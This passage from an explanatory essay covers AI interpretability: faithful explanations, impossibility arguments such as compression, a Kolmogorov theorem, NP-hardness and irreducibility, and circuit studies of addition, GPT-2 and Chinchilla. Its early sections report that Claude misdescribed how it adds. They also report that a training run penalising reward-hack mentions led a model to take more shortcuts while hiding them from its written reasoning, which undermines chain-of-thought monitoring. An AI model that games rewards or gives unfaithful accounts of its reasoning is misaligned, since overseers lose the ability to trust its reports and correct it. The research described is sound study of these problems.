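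Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they like. The proposal only requires them to disclose their choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It has so far been tested only on small models, and finding questions that distinguish the candidate explanations in a large network remains an open problem.

### A model's account of itself

A language model can explain its own behaviour on request. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, so you write 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model's activations showed a different method. One route through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language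 Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

Claude's account was plausible and behaviourally faithful, because carrying the 1 gives the right answer to every sum. A tester who checked only sums could not refute it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts in which people explain it, but had to learn to do arithmetic by whatever means worked in training, so its explanation need not match its method.

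Other models may add in yet another way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating around the helix, much as you add hours on a clock face. So a faithful explanation of how one model adds may be false of another model.

Sometimes Claude described work that it may not have done. In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025), Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, discusses easy questions that the model could answer more or less at once. Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers' tools showed "no evidence at all of this having occurred". This is weaker evidence of a false explanation than the 36 + 59 case, where the researchers found a method that the model used instead. The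 tools only approximate the model and don't capture how it shifts attention between parts of the prompt, so they could have missed a calculation.

### When the explanation comes before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. There is more reason to think this text is faithful than an account given afterwards, because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes, so they can influence the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. But the reasoning can leave things out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing laboratories call this monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

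Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) gives a good example of this fragility involving reward hacks, shortcuts that let a model score well without doing the task properly. Google's researchers looked back at a small training run in which the penalty for shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

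Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. Then the number that appeared in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number that did not rose from 11 to 46. A person who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which suggests that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. This was a small run that went into no released product, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. The direction is easy to understand, though, because a model penalized for writing down a shortcut can raise its score either by dropping the shortcut or by not writing it down.

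*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that in the early stages of training that rewards answers a computer can check, a model's written reasoning may come to reflect its internal computation better, even though no one aimed for this. The improvement depended heavily on the training data, especially on how diverse they were. OpenAI likewise finds its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor today but warns that this could change. Developers therefore have to check again whether a model's reasoning is faithful whenever they train it further.

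### How to test an explanation

An explanation should predict cases that were not used to build it, preferably cases of a different kind. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a linear model imitated a neural network that estimated Californian house prices. The linear model accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs for homes in the middle of the income range, but only 29% for the poorest tenth. Someone who tested it only on middle incomes would have badly misjudged how the network treated the poor. The explanation of the Donkey Kong transistors would probably fail this test too, since other programs are likely to need the same operations.

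Researchers can't catch an explanation that gets every output right for the wrong reasons, as Claude's account of addition did, by testing new cases alone. They have to intervene by changing something inside the model and checking whether the explanation predicts the result. For example, if researchers put both switches up in the lamp network that uses the sum and force its second neuron to zero, the true explanation predicts that the output will jump from 0 to 2, because nothing cancels the sum. The "difference" explanation predicts no change, because it implies the neuron was already at zero. The output does jump to 2, so a single intervention refutes an explanation that was right about every normal switch position. Researchers can test written reasoning in a similar way, by altering one step and seeing whether the answer changes.

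Finally, an explanation of a trained network should be better than the one the same method gives for a random network. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained numbers for each word and randomising the layers above, as in the geography experiment, tests whether those layers added anything. Comparing the network with an earlier stage of its training shows what the later stages contributed.

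These comparisons need little enough computation to run on large models. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, twenty random versions are enough to reach the 5% threshold, and some kinds require no more computation than running the model once.

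## Arguments that a complete and readable explanation cannot exist

Researchers can test an explanation of one behaviour, but a company that wants to rule out defects needs an account of everything its model might do. Some critics argue that nobody will ever write a readable one. They give four reasons: the account would be too long to grasp, a theorem sets a minimum for its length, finding it would take too much computation, and nothing predicts a complicated system faster than running it.

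### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the simplest case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their target is mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The weights of an advanced model, which hold its abilities, fill terabytes.
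2. People can work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. Nobody can shrink terabytes to a paragraph without losing the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers.
4. Risks often arise in edge cases.
5. So an explanation short enough to grasp will miss dangerous behaviour.

The size of the weights file is only an upper limit on how much there is to explain, because a network can store the same thing many times. The AI Frontiers essay itself notes that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) mentions the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match it if trained alone. But even the smaller network would hold far more than a paragraph could explain. If only a thousandth of a terabyte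 mattered, the remaining gigabyte would be as long as 180 million words of English, or about 17 months of nonstop reading.

A paragraph, roughly what a person can keep in mind at once, is also a strange limit for an explanation. Mechanics repair airliners using manuals thousands of pages long that nobody has memorised.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their third premise by arguing that if a paragraph did capture a model's behaviour, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". This is persuasive for pedestrians, but a short description doesn't always lead to a small, fast program. The rules of chess fit on a few pages. Adding the instruction "always choose a move that leads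 to the best result against perfect play" describes a perfect player, but no computer is fast enough to follow that instruction from the opening position. A large network could likewise have a short description that nobody can use to run it with less computation. Nobody could use such a description to predict what the network will do next, either.

The essay also argues that some decisions have no short reason. A driver who chooses one parking space over the next may be responding to many small influences. Suppose a lender's model adds up 10,000 equally weighted factors, of which 5,020 favour approving a loan and 4,980 favour refusing it. The model approves the loan, but nobody can name five factors that decided it, because they all counted equally. At least 21 would have to switch sides to reverse the result. Saying that slightly more factors favoured approval is short and accurate, but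 of little use to a borrower.

The point about edge cases is the strongest part of the argument. A summary can leave out common cases and keep rare ones, though. The leaflet in a box of pills lists rare side effects and contains little about how the pills work. Someone could write a similar leaflet for a model, but only if they already knew its rare failures, and one reason to look inside a model is to find unknown failures.

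Sarkar expects the problem to get worse as models grow. People can take in only so much information, so a useful explanation has to stay about the same length and will leave out a larger share of what a larger model computes. This is true of the raw arithmetic, but a model with ten times as many weights may not have ten times as much in it that a reader needs to know.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explanations built up from a model's smallest parts, partly because of the poor record of specific tools. They still think people should try to understand models, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

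### A theorem about length

The compression argument relies on an intuition about file sizes. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, replace that intuition with a proof. They show that four things cannot all be true:

1. The task is complex, meaning that no short program produces the right outputs from the inputs.
2. The model performs the task well.
3. The explanation is completely faithful.
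4. The explanation is short enough for a person to read.

Here, an explanation is "completely faithful" if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes. This definition concerns only outputs, so the explanation need not follow the model's internal steps, although the proof also works if the internal activations count as part of the output.

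They measure the complexity of the task by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The first million digits of pi look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because a program that prints it has to contain essentially the whole record. *Conditional* complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the output when given the input.

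The measure of performance is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the right output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and the log perplexity, its logarithm to base 2, is 3 bits. A model that is certain of the right output has a log perplexity of zero.

In binary units, the theorem is

E[−log *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[*L* + 2 log(*L* + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)] + *c*

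Here *X* is an input, *Y* is the right output, and E is the average over inputs and outputs that occur in use. *Q*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability the model gives to the right output, so the first term is the average log perplexity. *L* is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with *X*, and *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the conditional complexity. The constant *c* doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The term 2 log(*L* + 1) is small, about 40 bits when *L* is a million. So, roughly, log perplexity plus explanation length must be at least the complexity of the right outputs.

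The proof treats the explanation as part of a program for decompressing data:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability that the model gives to each possible output.
2. Lay the outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability.
3. Identify the right output by writing down, in binary, a point inside its stretch. Long stretches need few digits. A stretch of 1/8 needs about three, plus a few to be safe, and in general the number of digits is close to the log perplexity.
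4. Put the explanation, these digits and a fixed decoding program together. The result is a program that prints the right output when given the input.
5. No such program can be shorter than the conditional complexity, because that is the length of the shortest one.

The small logarithmic term pays for marking where the explanation ends and the digits begin.

### A book of coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and prints the results in a book. The input asks for the whole list, and the right output is the list. Fewer than one in a thousand such lists can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list itself, so the complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits. Here is what the theorem requires for three models, ignoring the small terms:

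| Model | Log perplexity | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every toss | 1,000,000 bits | None |
| Knows the first half and guesses the rest | 500,000 bits | 500,000 bits |
| Knows the whole book | 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

"It gives heads and tails equal odds every time" is a complete explanation of the model that guesses. The model that knows the book needs an explanation from which somebody could reconstruct the book. That explanation would be more than four times as long as the record for memorising pi cited by Suzuki and Wang, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

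This argument works only if the tosses are fixed in advance. If someone tossed the coin again after every request, no model could do better than guess. The model's log perplexity would already be a million bits, and a one-sentence explanation would be enough. Suzuki and Wang make the same point more generally. If they replace complexity in their inequality with entropy, the usual measure of randomness, it no longer implies anything about the length of the explanation. The theorem is about answers that are fixed but follow no short rule, such as the entries in a phone book.

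### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is much weaker when applied to one question at a time. A program can always print an output by storing it in full, so the complexity of an output can't be much more than its length. That length is one bit for a coin toss and about 20,000 bits for a 500-word reply in plain English characters. If a model always gives the same reply to a question, then "It responds with the following text", followed by the text, is a completely faithful explanation of what it does with that question, and is short enough to read, though it isn't a good explanation.

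Suzuki and Wang extend the result to whole models: an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input. This alone gives a minimum no larger than the model's longest reply. Getting a minimum close to the size of a large model requires combining many questions into a single input and their answers into a single output, as in the coin example. This is fair, because an explanation of the whole model has to cover all those answers anyway. But the larger minimum then applies only to an explanation of all the answers together, and doesn't limit how short an engineer's explanation of one answer can be.

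Nobody knows how large the minimum is for a real language model. Suzuki and Wang say there is little hope of calculating it, and they treat the complexity of human language as a hypothesis. Their evidence is that programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived. But failing to find a short program doesn't prove that there isn't one. The digits of pi look random, yet a short program can generate them. Still, language models can reproduce many birthdays, place names and spellings that don't follow from any short rule, so it would be very surprising if the minimum were as small as a paragraph.

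There is also a maximum to how long a complete explanation needs to be. A model's weights and code together count as a completely faithful explanation under this definition, because anyone can run them to get the probabilities. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model's seven billion weights, stored at eight bits each, come to 56 billion bits. At their estimated reading speed of about four billion bits a year, reading them would take 14 years without a break. So a complete explanation of every model already exists, and the dispute is about whether there is a much shorter one.

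A long explanation may be readable, but Suzuki and Wang assume that it is not, whatever it contains. They have a good answer to the objection that a long text might be easy to follow if it is regular. If a text repeats itself, someone can write a shorter version, and the theorem applies to that too. But a phone book can't be shortened much, and anyone can use it. Similarly, an explanation of the model that stores the coin tosses could consist of one sentence about how the model works, "It finds the toss in this list and reports it", followed by a million bits of data about the coin.

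The theorem doesn't distinguish facts that a model has stored from methods that it uses, so its inequality is the same whichever accounts for most of the model's complexity. A language model's methods might fit in a book of reasonable length if most of its complexity consists of stored facts, but they might not if the methods are themselves a large collection of unrelated tricks.

Finally, the theorem covers only explanations that are right about everything. Accepting some errors can shorten an explanation, but how much depends on what the model has learned. It saves very little with the coin tosses, where an explanation that may get 1% of them wrong still needs about 919,000 bits. But suppose another model answers a million yes-or-no questions by a simple rule, except for 10,000 questions, scattered without any pattern, on which it gives the opposite answer. A complete explanation needs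 about 81,000 bits to identify the exceptions. An explanation that may be wrong 1% of the time needs only the rule, but it saves those bits by leaving out every exception.

Suzuki and Wang accept this trade-off. They recommend that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that regulators assume every explanation is incomplete.

### When the search takes too long

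A short explanation could exist and still be impossible to find in practice. Computer scientists have studied this by asking how the work of finding the circuit behind a behaviour grows with the size of the network. The argument from their results is:

1. To explain a behaviour, researchers must find the smallest circuit that produces it.
2. This problem is NP-hard, even for simple networks.
3. Nobody has a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time once the cases are large.
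4. So researchers cannot explain the behaviour of large networks.

The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to try every set of neurons. A network with only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has found a method for NP-hard problems that is always much better than this kind of search, and most computer scientists think none exists.

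Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many questions about circuits are intractable, and that many remain so even if researchers accept approximate answers. This matters because accepting an approximate answer is the usual way to deal with an intractable problem.

Some less ambitious questions are easy. One that Adolfi and colleagues identify is finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which has to work and contain at least one part it can't do without, but need not be the smallest. Suppose a researcher removes a network's neurons in a fixed order until none is left. The behaviour is there at the start and gone at the end, so at some step removing one neuron must destroy it. The researcher can find such a step by testing the halfway point, then the middle of a half that must contain one, and so on. This takes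 about 20 tests, even with a million neurons. The neurons left just before that step form a working circuit, and the neuron removed at that step is one it needs, though the circuit may also include many parts that do nothing.

Similar results exist for explanations that cite a model's inputs. A "sufficient reason" is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other facts are. If a lender's model refuses everyone who has unpaid debts and no income, those two facts are a sufficient reason for a refusal. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for a decision tree and probably harder still for a neural network.

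The result for decision trees is a good reason to doubt the argument's first premise. Anyone can follow the branch that led to a refusal, and the answers along it always give the applicant a readable sufficient reason, though it may not be the smallest one. If finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable even for a model this easy to follow, that difficulty can't be what makes neural networks opaque. Trees do have an advantage with another kind of explanation, the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. A computer can find this quickly for a tree, but the problem is NP-hard for a neural network.

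Bassan and colleagues also found that explaining a model's decisions in general can be easier than explaining a single one. Suppose a model refuses 90% of all applicants but only 40% of the self-employed. When it refuses a self-employed applicant, adding "self-employed" to the explanation lowers the probability of refusal from 90% to 40%. Adding a fact can therefore make an explanation of one decision worse, so a search for an explanation can't safely rule out combinations of facts early. Averaged over all applicants, though, adding a fact never makes the decisions less predictable.

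This allows a simple method that starts with all the facts the model uses and tests each in turn, dropping it if the remaining facts still predict the model's decisions well enough on average. With 20 facts, this takes 20 tests instead of up to 1,048,576. Nothing more can be dropped from the resulting list, though a shorter list may exist. Bassan and colleagues prove that the method works for any model, including neural networks, if the average is over a fixed set of recorded cases. But the list shows only which facts matter, not how the model combines them, and it reveals little about cases unlike the recorded ones.

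A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst cases. It shows that every known method fails on some networks, but a mathematician may have designed those networks to be difficult. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, but companies train networks every day because good weights are enough. Programs that check the design of computer chips routinely solve very large NP-hard problems. Trained networks might be similarly manageable, and researchers are still working on rigorous methods. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from February 2026, is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

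However, nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases. Some have backup routes that take over when researchers remove a part, which suggests that not all of them are easy. The hardness results are best read as a warning that no method will work for every network and every question, so researchers have to show that their method works on the network they are studying.

### Nothing faster than running it

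Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between. Some processes seem to allow no such shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them and see. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Nobody can predict an irreducible process faster than by running it.
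2. A large model acting in a complicated environment is an irreducible process.
3. A good explanation would let people predict what the model will do without running it.
4. So a large model has no good explanation.

Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that produces the next row by a simple rule. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. If the first row has a single black cell, the middle cell in successive rows is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on, with no obvious pattern. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a quicker way to find the colour of the middle cell in a distant row than working through all the rows above it.

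This example counts against the argument, because Rule 30 has a complete explanation that fits in a sentence. A reader who knows the rule understands why every cell has its colour, even though they can't work out the millionth row without computing the rows before it. The third premise is therefore too strong, since an explanation can be complete and readable without providing a faster way to get the answer.

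A system can also be unpredictable in detail but predictable in other respects. Nobody can foresee how a game of chess will go, but you can prove from the rules that a bishop that starts on a white square will never reach a black one. Sarkar gives a similar example from physics, where engineers can model how a fluid flows with equations that ignore its individual particles. For safety, a guarantee like the one about the bishop would often be more useful than a prediction of exactly what a model will write. Knowing that a model will never help someone build a bomb, for example, would matter much more to a developer than knowing which words it will use to refuse.

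Whether large models are irreducible is an open question. People who think they are usually compare them to brains and ecosystems, which are hard to predict for reasons that may or may not apply to models. A language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce each fragment of text, and developers can replay those steps exactly. The comparison is better for AI agents that work for days, because each action changes the environment in which they choose the next one, so a small early difference could have large effects later.

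If agents are irreducible, the argument also implies that testers can learn what an agent does in the real environment only by running it there, when it is too late to prevent any harm. Irreducibility would therefore be a poor reason to give up on explanations in favor of tests. A general truth about how the agent works might apply in environments that nobody has tried, whereas the result of one test run might not.

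### Partial explanations and manuals

An explanation can give people much of what they want without being complete. Sarkar points out that people routinely explain their actions without accounting for everything in their heads. An employee who arrives late says that the bus was cancelled. A child who ate his brother's dessert says that the brother stole a sausage from him first. These explanations work because the listener has a particular alternative in mind. The child's mother wants to know why he took his brother's dessert, not why he eats dessert at all.

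A borrower can be satisfied in the same way, but a company that wants to rule out defects cannot. The company could use an explanation that covers one aspect of the model's behaviour on all inputs. For the model that stores the million coin tosses, the explanation "It finds the toss in a list and prints heads or tails" leaves out a million bits, but if it is true, the model will never print anything except heads or tails. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't rule out short guarantees of this kind. They are hard to establish for a large network because researchers would have to show that no other part of it can override the mechanism they have found.

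An explanation could cover more if it were arranged in layers, like a manual in which each page lists ten topics and points to a more detailed page on each. Someone could reach any one of a billion entries by reading nine pages. Reading the whole manual would take many lifetimes, but an engineer with a specific fault to fix wouldn't need to, just as a mechanic doesn't need to memorise an airliner's manual.

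A layered manual works only if two conditions hold. First, the model's contents must separate into topics, so that a reader can understand one entry without the rest. If every entry depended on all the others, an index would be no help. Second, the upper pages must accurately summarize what lies below them. A summary such as "gives cautious medical advice" is worse than useless if an entry far beneath it describes a rare case in which the advice is reckless. The manual can include such edge cases, but the reader still needs a way to find them.

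### Help from machines, and learning from them

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, and calls this a "dystopia of future science". But Krenn also thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article. The same tools might search an explanation of a billion entries for the few that a safety engineer ought to see.

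The engineer would then be relying on a second model that may be as opaque as the first. How serious this is depends on what the second model reports. If it reports an input that makes the first model give reckless advice, the engineer can try the input. If it supplies a formal proof that no such input exists, a simple program can check the proof. But if it reports only that it read everything and found nothing alarming, the engineer has no easy way to tell whether it missed something, so it is more trustworthy when it finds faults than when it finds none.

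People can also learn new concepts that make explanations shorter. Chess players say a piece is "pinned" when it can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. A commentator who uses the word can explain in one sentence what would otherwise take a paragraph. If a neural network uses concepts that people lack, an explanation of it may be long mainly because people have no words for those concepts.

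Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. They developed a method for extracting concepts from the network that seemed to go beyond what human players knew, and chose board positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters worked on these positions, and all four got better at solving them.

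The study of four grandmasters is direct but limited evidence against the idea that whatever a superhuman system has learned must be beyond human understanding. The group was very small and unusually able, and the study covered only concepts that the researchers had managed to extract, not everything AlphaZero had learned. The grandmasters learned by solving puzzles, without a verbal explanation. Newsroom America reports that their comments suggested they understood some of the ideas behind the moves, but that it is hard to tell how fully. Someone can learn to play the right move without being able to say why it is right, and in that case nobody has an explanation to write down.

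The method may also be hard to use outside chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists want to be able to justify their methods to colleagues. Been Kim, who worked on the study, continues to work on teaching people what networks know, although this may not succeed for complex scientific models.

Learning new concepts doesn't avoid the limit set by Suzuki and Wang's theorem either. The theorem assumes a fixed program for interpreting explanations, and its constant depends on how much is built into that program. A reader who has memorized the book of coin tosses needs only a short explanation of the model that contains it ("It answers from the book"), but that reader has had to memorize a million bits. A concept like the pin is much more worth learning, because a player learns it once and can use it in thousands of games. How much learning concepts helps people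 understand a network therefore depends on how often the network reuses them.

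## Tracing how a model produces one behaviour

None of the impossibility arguments shows how much of a real network people can explain, so researchers have tried to find out, usually by studying one behaviour at a time. They have made the most progress with tiny networks that only do arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 70 + 80 = 150, the answer is 37. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network had one layer, 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. Its training examples covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it memorised them long before it could add any others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got nearly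 all the other pairs right.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It gives each number a position on a circle, like a mark on a dial, and adds numbers by adding their angles. It relies on five dials that turn at different speeds. On the speed-14 dial, raising a number by 1 moves the pointer by 14/113 of a full turn. The other speeds are 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add 70 and 80, the network goes through these steps:

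1. It looks up the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which together fix the pointer's position. On the speed-14 dial, 70 is at 980/113 turns, or 76/113 without the full turns, and 80 is at 103/113.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. The rule for the cosine is the one taught at school: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Here the angles add up to 179/113 turns, which is the same position as 66/113.
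3. For every possible answer, it calculates the cosine of the gap between this position and the answer's own position. The cosine is 1 if they match and lower if they don't. The answer 37 is at 518/113 turns, or 66/113, so it scores 1.
4. It adds up the scores from all five dials, and the answer with the highest total wins.

One dial would not be enough. Eight steps on the speed-14 dial come to 112/113 of a turn, so the wrong answer 45 lands almost exactly where 37 does. The other dials tell them apart:

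| Answer | Speed 14 | Speed 35 | Speed 41 | Speed 42 | Speed 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

(The trained network counts speeds 42 and 52 about half as much again as the others, but the right answer still wins.)

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The other 5% seems to be noise, because the error on new sums fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's. When they removed the five frequencies from inside the network, it did no better than guessing, while removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly. These tests are stricter than the ones most explanations of learned models have passed.

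### Same sums, different methods

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks built much like this one often learn a different algorithm for the same sums, which it calls Pizza. The network finds the point halfway between the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. The halfway points for all pairs with the same sum lie on a single line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza side by side. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

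*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from several partial clues. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Each dial gives a clue of this kind. An explanation this abstract may hold for many networks, but an engineer who wants to change a particular weight still needs to know which version the network uses.

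Multiplication at first seemed much harder to interpret than addition. Networks that learned to multiply and take the remainder seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers suspected a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that earlier analyses had used the wrong coordinates. The network uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. When dividing by 7, for example, 3<sup>2</sup> leaves 2 and 3<sup>3</sup> leaves 6, so 2 × 6 leaves the same remainder as 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, a few clean frequencies appeared, much as in addition. When researchers fail for years to explain a network, their method of analysis may therefore be the reason.

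### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Jacob Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models, but his estimate had no defined unit of understanding. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes measuring how well people understand small networks by how short a proof of a network's accuracy they can write using what they know about it.

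Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, which takes a lot of computation but no understanding of how the network works. The networks in the study had one layer of attention and no ordinary neurons, and their task was to find the largest number in a list. If each list contains four numbers from 1 to 64, there are almost 17 million possible lists. But if the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof could instead check that each number gets more attention than any smaller one (2,016 pairs) and that the network copies each number correctly (64 cases). The real proofs are more complicated because they also have to account for everything else the weights do.

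*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general procedure in which researchers turn their explanation into a program that reads the weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Because the program has to check its claims against the weights, a false explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a program that takes nearly as long as trying every input, but it can't produce a false guarantee. In the list-finding networks, more understanding did lead to shorter proofs, and researchers could use the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was.

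The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern to them. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and the proof approximates six parts of the network, with an error of up to 2 points in each approximation. In practice most of these errors would cancel out, but the proof has to allow for all six going the wrong way. That adds up to 12 points, so the proof can't guarantee that the right answer wins. A large model has far more parts to approximate, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens. The researchers also learned nothing new from the proofs about how the networks work.

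### Which name comes next

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million weights and learned from ordinary text. The correct next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The model completes about 80% of such sentences correctly, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from one place in the text to another. The 26 heads fall into seven groups. Roughly, some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name.

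Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads could do the job without the rest, whether the researchers had missed any that mattered, and whether each one was needed. The results supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps. The behaviour was a rule about one type of sentence and can be written in a single line, but at the time they believed nobody had reverse-engineered a larger piece of natural behaviour in a language model from start to finish.

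### Choosing A, B, C or D

By 2023 the obvious worry was that such methods would fail on much larger models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied only the last part of how it answers multiple-choice questions, in which it has already identified the right answer and has to find the matching letter. Smaller versions can't do this. A version with 7 billion weights chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, although it did somewhat better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters.

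Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 blocks of ordinary neurons. Each adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its scores for the four answer letters from that total. This let Lieberum and colleagues calculate what every component contributed directly. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. They then ran the model on one question and inserted these components' activations from a question with a different answer. The model mostly switched to the second question's letter.

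So the methods for finding the important parts worked on a model of this size. Working out what the parts represent was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. The researchers guessed that the heads find it using a general code for "the Nth item in a list", and they could compress the signals involved to three numbers without any loss. Then they changed the format of the questions:

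- With different punctuation, or without the introductory sentence, the explanation worked as well as before.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The code therefore seems to represent partly an item's position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote out the heads' method as a short computer program, but warned that its labels only roughly describe what the heads do, and that the mismatch probably matters for odd inputs such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. They also couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect overall. An engineer could use this explanation to predict what Chinchilla does in an ordinary exam, but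 not reliably in an unusual one.

### Attribution graphs

The GPT-2 and Chinchilla studies each examined one task chosen in advance. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model arrives at the next word of almost any short prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The companion study by Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found among other things that Claude misdescribes how it adds. A graph takes several steps to make:

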